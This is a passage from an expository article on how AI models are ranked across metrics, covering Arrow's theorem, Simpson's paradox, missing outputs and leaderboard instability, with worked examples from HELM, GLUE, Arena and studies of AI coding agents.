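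P still beats Q on six of the nine tasks. Q moves ahead only because S beats P on three tasks and never beats Q. A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly weaker copy of its own model. The copy would lose to the original but lower rivals' ranks on the tasks where it beats them.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar case in HELM. On High School World History, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model changed the relative order of at least one pair of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

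How often a new model changes the order of the existing ones depends on the voting rule. Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard by adding models in random order and counted these changes. There were about 8 per run under the Borda count and 2.8 under Copeland. There were none under the plain average, because a model's average depends only on its own scores. The plain average loses this advantage if the tester rescales each column by the best and worst models present, as the earlier example with a weak fourth model showed.

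### Arrow's theorem

So far, each rule has had a different fault. Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, and the Borda count can let S decide between P and Q. In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid all such faults at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions, which translate to metrics and models as follows:

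- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every metric puts A above B, the result does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single metric gets its way on every pair of models it separates, regardless of the other metrics.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each metric orders A and B.

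Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three models and at least two metrics. Pairwise majority violates social ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. Ranking models by accuracy and using other metrics only to break ties satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

The proof shows that the other four conditions force one metric to be a dictator, and A, B and C are enough to see how. Call a group of metrics *decisive* if the result must put one model above another whenever every metric in the group does. By weak Pareto, all the metrics together are decisive. Suppose that task success and refusal are decisive without injection resistance. Both put B above C, so B must finish above C. The only question is where A goes:

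- If A finishes above C, task success has prevailed alone, because refusal and injection resistance both put C above A.
- If A doesn't finish above C, it must finish below B. Refusal has then prevailed alone, because task success and injection resistance both put A above B.

Suppose the combined ranking followed task success and put A above C. By independence, it must do the same in any other table where task success ranks A above C and the remaining metrics rank C above A, whatever that table contains about other models. Now suppose such a table includes a model D that every metric ranks below C. The combined ranking has A above C and C above D, so it must put A above D, however refusal and injection resistance order A and D. Task success alone therefore decides that pair too. Repeating the step extends this result to every pair, which makes task success a dictator.

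With more metrics, the same argument shows that when a decisive group is split in two, one part is decisive. Starting with all the metrics and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive metric. Unrestricted domain permits any table used in the argument, and social ordering rules out cyclic rankings, which could otherwise avoid this conclusion.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two models. With an odd number of metrics and no ties, pairwise majority meets all of the theorem's conditions.

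### What scores add to rankings

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem in choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that reasonable scientists can weigh these differently, so no single procedure for choosing a theory is the correct one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates, and found that if Arrow's conditions apply to theory choice, there are no acceptable procedures, rather than the many that Kuhn allowed.

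Okasha later called this conclusion puzzling, since scientists apparently can judge which theory is best overall. He considered avoiding the conclusion by accepting a dictator, such as fit with the data, and using simplicity or scope only to break ties. He rejected this because data contain noise, and a theory can fit the data best by fitting that noise, without being the best theory. The same objection applies to benchmarks. If accuracy always comes first, a 0.1-point lead in accuracy outweighs any difference in safety, even when a new set of questions could reverse that lead.

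Okasha preferred a way around Arrow's theorem that the economist Amartya Sen had found, which is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking doesn't show how large a gap is, or how a gap on one metric compares with a gap on another. Sen proved that knowing the size of the gaps within each metric is not enough. A tester may know that B leads C by 5 points on refusal and trails by 45 on injection resistance, but if anyone may stretch or shift each metric's scale separately, the tester can't tell from those numbers which gap is bigger. Once the tester fixes how a point on one metric compares with a point on another, some rules can satisfy Arrow's other conditions, including a plain average.

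Some rules for combining metrics don't require a shared unit. If no score is negative and zero means a complete absence of the quality, a tester can compare percentage gains across metrics. The geometric mean does this, and it meets Arrow's other conditions on such scores. But the last section showed that it can reverse the ranking of two models when the tester counts failures instead of successes. Both rates have a meaningful zero, so the tester still has to choose which one to use.

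Okasha's example comes from Bayesian statistics, where a theory's score is the product of two probabilities: how plausible the theory was before the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Both are on the same fixed scale, so the product can rank theories without a dictator and without letting a third theory affect the order of two others. Many other formulas could also do this, so avoiding Arrow's problem still leaves Kuhn's problem of choosing among them, which for benchmarks means choosing the weights.

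Not everyone accepted this diagnosis. In *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, Rizza (2014) agreed that the theorem comes from a problem of information but denied that the problem lies in the rule's inputs. Stegenga (2015) argued that richer information cannot rescue theory choice. Morreau (2015) defended Kuhn in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply that reuses Okasha's title. Elsewhere, Morreau conceded that relying only on comparisons is unrealistic, since scientists can often measure qualities such as fit with the data.

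Sen's escape from Arrow's theorem suits AI metrics better than most of Kuhn's criteria, because a tester can count how many attacks succeeded, while it is hard to say how much more fruitful one theory is than another. Testing can't supply the exchange rate between metrics, but once someone has justified one, Arrow's theorem is no objection to averaging the scores. The theorem is a problem for a tester who hoped to avoid needing an exchange rate by switching to rankings.

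Grades are a compromise between rankings and scores. Each metric could label each model excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the tester could rank models by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters (here, metrics), this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The method works only if a grade means the same thing on every metric. If the thresholds for grades can vary freely between metrics, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

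A median also doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest scores are. If the percentages are used as grades, A, B and C have medians of 70, 80 and 85. B's median would still be 80 if its resistance to prompt injection fell from 40 to zero.

### Patterns that rule out cycles

Arrow's first condition, that the rule must handle every combination of rankings, is also open to challenge. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that voters can change their minds, but a moral criterion may be able to rank the same options in only one way. Her objection seems just as strong for metrics, since accuracy ranks three models in only one order once the responses and the scorer are fixed.

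Zhang and Hardt answer this with a version of the theorem that lets the models vary instead. A public benchmark has to rank whatever models people submit, and the submissions could in principle produce any combination of rankings. But their independence condition is stricter. If tasks split the same way over two different pairs of models, both pairs must come out in the same order. That seems fair for a leaderboard, which shouldn't treat models differently because of their names.

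But real metrics don't produce every combination equally often. For instance, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns of rankings that guarantee pairwise majority produces no cycle. Pairwise majority then also meets Arrow's other conditions, except unrestricted domain.

Rankings are **single-peaked** if the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric has one top model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest somewhere else. With three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings cannot produce a majority cycle if the number of voters (here, metrics) is odd.

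**Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though which group is on top may vary by metric. With three models, at least one is never ranked in the middle. The guarantee again requires an odd number of metrics.

Under **near-consensus**, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. Any disagreements must then involve the same two neighbours in the ranking, and disagreement over one pair can't create a cycle among three models.

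Models A, B and C fail all three tests. Each ranks last on one metric and in the middle on another, and any two of the metrics disagree about the order of two pairs of models.

The Human Aging subject in HELM is single-peaked even though each metric has a different winner:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
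| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

No metric ranks the June version of GPT-4 last, so it can sit in the middle of the line. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 comes second. Gordienko and colleagues call such a ranking well-behaved, and it contains no cycle, but it can still be a poor guide to which model to use. Here the most accurate model comes last. It loses to GPT-3.5 despite a lead of more than nine points in accuracy, because it was 0.09 seconds slower and its answers were about a hundredth of a character longer.

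### How often real metrics produce cycles

Gordienko and colleagues checked how common cycles are by combining 83 sets of models, 42 sets of metrics and all 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 cases. Pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking, without cycles, in 93.65% of them. Random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics would have done so in 66.64%. When they used three metrics at a time, the result depended heavily on which three:

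| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics check the same answers and differ only in how much extra text or formatting they tolerate, so three of them hardly ever conflict. When two of them vote alongside one efficiency metric, they outvote it on almost every pair, so the majority ranking is roughly an accuracy ranking. Only the last row resembles a choice between separate qualities, and almost one in five of its cases had no consistent ranking.

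The number of models also strongly affects how often cycles appear. With three models and three metrics, 98.3% of HELM cases were consistent, but so are 94.4% of random cases, because only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle. With nine models and three metrics, 80.0% of HELM cases were consistent, compared with 14.2% of random ones. Real metrics produce cycles far less often than random rankings do, but cycles can still be common on a leaderboard with many models.

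In another search, Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with the 93.65% because the search used a different set of six metrics and counted a subject if any three metrics and any three models formed a cycle. Six metrics contain 20 sets of three, and 22 models contain 1,540, so each subject had up to about 30,000 chances to produce a cycle. Cycles can therefore be rare in any particular comparison and still appear in most subjects.

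Someone choosing a model may need only a winner, which is easier to find than a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven methods on accuracy, training time and testing time, using 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of datasets for older machine learning methods. A majority vote across the three metrics gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, but on 61 datasets some method beat each of the others by majority. For the remaining 19, the researchers looked for a shortlist instead.

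The winner is also more stable than the full ranking. Using accuracy, time and length in HELM, the exam questions were redrawn at random for the cases that had a consistent ranking. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the redraws, while the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. None of these metrics measures safety, so the results don't show how often a mix of safety and capability metrics would produce a cycle.

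### When the choice of rule hardly changes the ranking

When voters mostly agree, almost any sensible rule will produce much the same ranking. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 ranking methods in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*. They had 20 reasoning models each make 80 attempts at every problem in four sets of 30 competition mathematics problems. On each set, the other methods had an average tau of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, and between 19 and 34 of them matched it exactly. The methods that differed most from it were a few voting rules, such as versions of minimax, and methods that give harder problems more weight. The lowest tau on each set was between 0.68 and 0.79.

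Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Every attempt is either right or wrong, so one model beats another on an attempt only if it is right and the other is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, neither gains on the other. The model with more head-to-head wins therefore always has more correct answers, and pairwise majority must match the accuracy ranking. Arithmetic doesn't force agreement between metrics such as refusal and task success. The low correlations that Rofin and colleagues found on GLUE, where the tasks differed more, better indicate what can happen when the voters measure different things.

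For the mathematics problems, the amount of data affected the ranking more than the choice of rule usually did. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per problem, even the best method on each set produced rankings with an average tau of 0.78 to 0.86 against the accuracy ranking from all 80 attempts. A tester with one attempt per problem would gain more from running extra attempts than from looking for a better voting rule.

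## Simpson's paradox: when pooled results reverse the results in every group

Two models can swap places even when there is only one metric and no votes to count. In the invented table, A came first on task success and B second. Suppose a company then tries both models on its own work and gives each of them 100 tasks:

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
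| B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

A does better than B on both easy and hard tasks, but B leads by 12 points overall because 80% of B's tasks were easy, while 80% of A's were hard.

This is *Simpson's paradox*, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, define it for two options and two groups as one option having the higher success rate in both groups but not in the pooled data. This includes cases where the pooled rates are tied, as in Simpson's own example. Treated patients survived more often than untreated ones among both men and women, but in the pooled data exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survived. A *Simpson reversal* is the stricter case where the pooled order is the opposite of the order in every group, as with A and B.

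### Why identical items rule it out

A model's pooled score is an average of its group scores, weighted by the share of its items in each group. Let *a*<sub>g</sub> and *b*<sub>g</sub> be the success rates of A and B in group *g*, and let *u*<sub>g</sub> and *v*<sub>g</sub> be the shares of A's and B's items that fall in that group. A's lead in the pooled scores is then

Σ*u*<sub>g</sub>*a*<sub>g</sub> − Σ*v*<sub>g</sub>*b*<sub>g</sub> = Σ*u*<sub>g</sub>(*a*<sub>g</sub> − *b*<sub>g</sub>) + Σ(*u*<sub>g</sub> − *v*<sub>g</sub>)*b*<sub>g</sub>.

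The first sum on the right compares the two models on A's mix of items. The second is how much B's score would change if B had A's mix instead of its own. In the example, A gains 9 points from being better and loses 21 from having harder tasks, so it ends up 12 points behind B.

If both models answer the same items, *u*<sub>g</sub> equals *v*<sub>g</sub> in every group and the second sum is zero. The first sum is positive whenever A is better in every group, so A must also lead overall. A Simpson reversal therefore cannot occur on a benchmark where every model answers the same questions and the score is the plain average, however the questions are grouped. This also holds when the models answer different items, as long as each group makes up the same share of both models' items.

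Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that a reversal also requires each model's success rate to differ between the groups. If B succeeded on 50% of both the easy and the hard tasks, it would score 50% on any mix, while A would score at least 60%.

Models can easily receive different mixes of tasks outside a fixed benchmark. Visitors to a voting site bring their own questions, and a company's staff may send the difficult tasks to the model they trust most.

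### Missing and invalid outputs

A fixed benchmark no longer prevents Simpson's paradox when answers are missing. Suppose A and B each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and B times out on 80 of the hard ones. A succeeds on 150 of its 200 tasks, or 75%. B succeeds on 85 easy tasks and 10 of the 20 hard tasks it finishes. A tester who drops the timeouts gives B 95 out of 120, or 79%, and ranks it above A, although A has the higher success rate on both easy and hard tasks. Counting the timeouts as failures would give B 47.5%.

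Rates of missing answers can differ widely between models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway the yes-or-no verdicts of judge models, could not extract a verdict from 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's responses and 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, against 0.05% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rate also depended on the test condition, so the missing verdicts were not a random sample. On InjecAgent, the prompt injection benchmark, valid-output rates ranged from 38.7% to 100%.

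*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese form of fortune-telling. When invalid outputs were counted as wrong, Kimi-K3 ranked first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third. When invalid outputs were excluded, Qwen3.8-Max ranked first. This change is not necessarily a Simpson reversal, which would also require a model it overtook to be better in every group of questions.

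In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, all 17 models returned text for 187 of the 222 questions. Limiting the comparison to those questions left the first eight places unchanged and moved no score by more than 1.3 points. Using only the questions that every model answered rules out a Simpson reversal, but if one model fails to answer a question, the method drops that question for all the others, including any that answered it well.

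Testers can also keep every item and count invalid outputs as wrong. *LDU-Bench* (2026), a test of spotting defects in chip manufacturing, does this on the grounds that a model that can't follow the required format is less useful in practice. This makes sense when the model caused the failure, but not when the tester's network did. If the cause is unclear, testers can report a range. For example, a model with 80% of its valid answers right and 22.3% of its answers missing would have scored between 62% and 84% on the full set. AMEL similarly assigned all the missing verdicts in the ways that would most strengthen or weaken its main result.

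### Metrics that are not plain averages

Identical items don't prevent a reversal if the metric is something other than a mean over items. F1, which combines precision and recall, is the most common example. It can also be written as

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed).

Suppose two classifiers, X and Y, check the same 400 records for unsafe ones. The records are split into two groups. The first has 100 unsafe and 100 harmless records, and the second has 20 unsafe and 180 harmless ones.

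| Classifier and group | Caught | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first group | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Y, first group | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| X, second group | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Y, second group | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.33 |
| X, pooled | 110 | 60 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Y, pooled | 94 | 10 | 26 | 0.84 |

X has a higher F1 than Y in both groups but a lower F1 overall. A group's weight in the pooled F1 is its share of the denominator, which depends on the classifier's answers. X's 60 false alarms give the second group 34% of the weight in X's score, compared with 11% in Y's. This reversal can't happen with accuracy, because each group's weight is its share of the items, which is the same for both classifiers. Y classifies about 92% of the second group correctly and X about 70%, so X is not ahead in both groups on accuracy.

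Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, studied the extreme case where every item is its own group. Developers sometimes train a model to raise the average of an F1-type score computed on single items, hoping that this will raise F1 on the whole dataset. For a yes-or-no task with *n* items and *e* errors, Yuan and colleagues show that the average is

1 − *e* / ((1 + γ)*n*),

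where γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since *e*/*n* is just the error rate, the developer is really training for accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to recognise paraphrases and tracked both scores. The averaged score and the whole-set score moved in opposite directions in 59 of 115 training steps. In machine translation, the same happened with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, at 77 of the 195 points they sampled. Many of these movements were probably tiny, because neighbouring training steps produce very similar models. But two unrelated scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so on the paraphrase task the averaged score was nearly useless for judging whether a single step had improved F1.

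### Users as the groups

The mix of users can have the same effect as the mix of tasks. In *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) examined two ways to check whether a recommender system, such as the one behind a social media feed, treats two groups of creators equally. One compares how prominently each user sees relevant items from the two groups, and the other pools all users before making the comparison.

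In one small example, a recommender ranks relevant orange items below relevant blue ones for both a frequent user and a casual user. When the two users' results are pooled, however, the orange items have the better average position, 4.3 against 4.7. This happens because the recommender has less information about the casual user and ranks everything relevant to that user lower, and more of the blue items are relevant to the casual user.

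Prost and colleagues found a similar conflict in a real recommender. In the pooled data, relevant items from one group of creators got less exposure than those from the other group. After the data were reweighted so that both groups had similar users, the same items got more exposure. They prove that matching users this way recovers the average gap within users, which applies the earlier argument about identical mixes to people. The real case is weaker than the example because it shows only that the average gap changed sign. The gap could still have had different signs for different kinds of users.

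Recommender logs can also distort comparisons between models. A deployed system decides which items people see, so a new model may score well only because it resembles the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a small set of heavily promoted items could cancel or reverse the result that held for most interactions. They split the data by how likely the old system was to show each item. The resulting rankings agreed better with a test on randomly shown items, with Kendall's tau improving by 14% on one dataset and 40% on another. This paper, too, uses the term more loosely than to mean a reversal in every group, since a result that holds for most interactions may not hold for the promoted items.

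### What it is not

A majority cycle needs at least three models and involves no pooled score, while a Simpson reversal needs only two models.

Changing the weights in an average also differs from a Simpson reversal. In the earlier example, A overtook C once task success had enough weight, but C was better on the other two metrics. When one model is better on every metric, it has the higher average under any positive weights, as long as both models get the same weights. In a Simpson reversal, each model has its own weights, and usually nobody has chosen them.

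People also use the name "Simpson's paradox" when an average hides a weak group without any reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether reducing one kind of bias in a language model makes other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no such effect, but in ambiguous contexts the models did significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, although the results did not reverse in every group. A plain average over identical items can hide a weak group in the same way, so a tester who has ruled out Simpson's paradox still has to check each group.

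### Which figure to act on

The table of A and B doesn't show which model the company should buy. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this point in 1981 by attaching two stories to the same numbers:

| | Men, or tall plants | Women, or short plants | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients, or white variety | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Untreated patients, or black variety | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

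In the medical story, success means recovery. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway. That is the only reason the treatment looks good in the pooled data, so a doctor should go by the separate figures for men and women and not prescribe it. In the farming story, success means a high yield. The white variety does worse among both tall and short plants, but more of its plants grow tall, and tall plants yield more. A farmer can't choose a plant's height separately from its variety, so the pooled figure is the right one, and the white variety is better.

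Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal diagrams, traces the difference to what causes the mix of groups. Under his *back-door criterion*, comparing within groups is justified when the grouping variable is not a consequence of the choice and blocks every path in the diagram that links choice and outcome through an arrow into the choice. Sex meets this criterion in the medical story, provided nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. Height fails it because the variety affects height.

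The same reasoning applies to A and B. If staff sent A the hard tasks because they trusted it more, difficulty came before the choice of model, and the company should compare the models within groups. On an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, A would score 75% and B 67.5%. On any other mix given to both models, A would lead by 5 to 10 points.

Now suppose the company assigned tasks at random, and "easy" means that the model asked a clarifying question before starting. B asked one on 80 tasks and A on 20. Asking questions is part of how B works, so the benefit should count in B's score, and its 78% is the figure to use.

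This problem arises in practice with AI agents, because each runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives an AI model its tools and instructions. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), raw leaderboard averages may combine results from different scaffolds and sets of tasks. A statistical model can separate these effects, but the resulting ranking deliberately excludes the scaffold's contribution. That suits a developer who plans to build a new scaffold around the AI model. Someone buying the finished agent also gets its scaffold, so they should want a ranking that includes the scaffold's contribution but still compares agents on the same tasks.

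Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object that Pearl's approach assumes the analyst already knows the causal relations, and that the data alone can't rule out a hidden cause. For example, staff might have sent A the urgent tasks as well as the hard ones, but recorded only the difficulty. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also point out that for some data both the pooled and the per-group figures are meaningful and answer different questions. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't give the company another way to choose. Assigning tasks at random, or running both models on the same tasks, avoids most of these problems.

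### How often it happens in AI evaluation

True Simpson reversals between AI models appear to be rare. Many benchmarks give every model the same items and report a mean, which makes a reversal impossible. Even when the mix of items can differ between models, only certain combinations of scores and group sizes produce one. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that a reversal occurs in about 2% of all possible tables with two options, two groups and two outcomes.

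The closest recent case compares ways of working rather than models. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from five AI coding agents. Some of the pull requests carried a tag crediting a co-author, usually a human.

| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
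| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

Co-authored requests did much worse overall but better for four of the five agents. Codex accounts for most of this discrepancy because it made 65% of the requests, had a high success rate and almost never credited a co-author. Yu and colleagues call the result a textbook Simpson's paradox, but the reversal isn't complete because co-authored requests also did worse for Codex. Only the gaps for Copilot and Devin are statistically clear.

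Those two gaps also mostly disappeared under closer comparison. Within the same code repositories, Devin's 33.5-point gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's fell from 41.2 to 36.2, then to a statistically insignificant 4.8 when the comparison included only requests with more than one commit (saved change). More than half of Copilot's requests without a co-author had been unfinished drafts. Only 38 requests without a co-author remained in the last comparison, so a moderate effect is still possible. Splitting the data by agent showed that the total was misleading, but an analyst who stopped there would have credited human help with a large benefit that may not exist.

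Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the agents themselves in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, using 7,156 requests from the same collection. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, and the agents had quite different mixes of work. Codex led Devin by 77.9% to 61.6% overall, while Devin led on tests by 64.7% to 59.6%. That one exception isn't Simpson's paradox, which would require Devin to lead on every type of work, and the lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

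The size of the effects helps explain why the mix of documentation and feature work did not reverse Codex's lead. Moving 40% of an agent's work from new features to documentation would raise its acceptance rate by about 6 points at the average rates, far less than the 16-point gap between Codex and Devin. A large reversal needs both a big difference in difficulty between task types and a very uneven mix of tasks across agents.

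Language can matter much more. On Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the overall ranking comes from a statistical model fitted to all the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings for languages, language families and types of task. Grok-4 came third overall but last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic, Hausa and Somali. On average, the overall top five moved 5 to 14 places in the rankings by language family.

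Moondra and colleagues mention Simpson's paradox as an analogy but report no pair of models whose order reverses in every language. They found strong disagreement between groups, which is a good reason to publish results by language even without a paradox.

Their evidence for the size of that disagreement is weaker. They included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is fewer than the number of models to rank, and tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. This can make small groups look more consistent than they are. Random groups of votes produced much less spread in the scores, which suggests that the language effect is partly real. But some pairs of models were never compared directly within a group. In the Italian creative writing votes, for example, Llama 4 beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an Amazon model, and the method still ranked all four.

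The overall ranking may also separate models better than Moondra and colleagues suggest. They say that a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning a vote. On the scale they describe, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, the chance would be 57%. A company with Arabic-speaking customers has reason to test Grok-4 in Arabic before buying it, but shouldn't reject it for its 52nd place alone.

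## Why leaderboard positions are unstable

*Rank instability* means that leaderboard positions change although the models haven't. One cause is chance variation in which questions a benchmark contains and which visitors vote. Adding a new model can also reorder the models already on the list, as adding S did to P and Q. Positions can also change when testers add or drop tasks, and when developers choose which version of a model to submit or train it for the test.

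Testers can also change the rankings by redefining a score. In autumn 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new formula for scoring how reliably models use the command line, and many models changed position. The new score measures failures per call, so a session without failures now counts in a model's favour.

### How a small gap becomes several places

Suppose ten models have true success rates half a point apart, from 78% to 82.5%, and a benchmark has 500 questions. Near 80%, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. A model's score will be off by at least that much about a third of the time, which is enough to move it past three neighbouring models even if their scores are exact. The benchmark would need 25,600 questions to cut the standard error to a quarter of a point, which is half the distance between neighbours.

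In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe submitting two identical copies of a model to the voting site Arena without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 and ranked five places apart, with four other models between them. That is one place for every 3.4 points, while the margin of error on each score was about 20 points in either direction. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four.

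### The more the tasks disagree, the more the ranking moves

Collecting more data reduces noise but not disagreement between tasks. Zhang and Hardt measured how much this disagreement destabilises the final ranking, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that rank models by win rate.

Their measure of *diversity* is 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement among several rankings. Identical rankings on every task give a diversity of 0, and random rankings on many tasks give a diversity close to 1.

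*Sensitivity* is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce with changes that leave the order of models on each task alone. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's answer key with random labels. If a share α of the labels survives, a model's expected score on the task goes from *s* to

α*s* + (1 − α)*p*,

where *p* is the score on randomly labelled questions. Since *p* is the same for every model, the second term can't affect the ranking. Adding noise to a task therefore does the same as giving it a weight of α. Zhang and Hardt searched for the values of α that would change the ranking most, and let one task count at least 100 times as much as another.

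| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the table |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the table |

The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was the number of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when it was the largest change in any one model's rank. GLUE helps explain the lower figure. Its tasks mostly agree and few pairs changed order, but one model still moved about 60 places.

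The milder version of the test is more worrying, because two reasonable testers could easily weight a task differently by a factor of two, whereas a hundredfold difference is hard to call an irrelevant change. When no task on the Open LLM Leaderboard could count more than twice as much as another, 13% of pairs of models still changed order and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

The Open LLM Leaderboard has six tasks, so random rankings would give an average diversity of about 0.83, almost exactly the value Zhang and Hardt found. They attributed the disagreement to varied tasks and a low bar for entry. Their choice of models probably contributed too, because they kept only the top 100 out of thousands, and these had similar averages. Among such models, one that is ahead on some tasks has to be behind on others.

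For the win-rate benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models, then added whichever weaker models would reorder that group most. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half the length of the list. But seven of the eleven benchmarks come from a suite with 26 image-generating models, where the top fifth is only five models and half the length of the list is two places. Missing scores, which Zhang and Hardt filled in with estimates, may also have weakened the correlations.

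This trade-off is an empirical pattern from 2024, not a law. Arrow's theorem inspired the measures but doesn't imply the result. Part of the pattern does follow from arithmetic, because if every task ranks the models in the same order, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding a model can change that order. The 0.96 also partly reflects how sensitivity is measured. When one task can count 100 times as much as the others, it can nearly determine the ranking, so sensitivity comes close to measuring how far the most unusual task departs from the average. This doesn't force the points onto a straight line, but the fitted lines include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which fix both ends. A benchmark could also have very diverse tasks and a stable winner, if one model came first on every task and only the order of the other models varied.

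Prompt wording can affect rankings in a similar way to the choice of tasks. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. When both tasks and prompts were resampled 1,000 times, the models' rank intervals overlapped at the top and bottom of the table. Giving one of the larger models its best prompt changed its rank little when its rivals kept their published scores. Most of the instability came from the rivals' prompts.

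### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and, as Moondra and colleagues describe, can pick either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. No visitor compares every model, so Arena needs a way to combine votes on different pairs. It uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a single score R. On Arena's scale, the probability that *a* beats *b* is

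1 / (1 + 10^(−(R<sub>a</sub> − R<sub>b</sub>)/400)).

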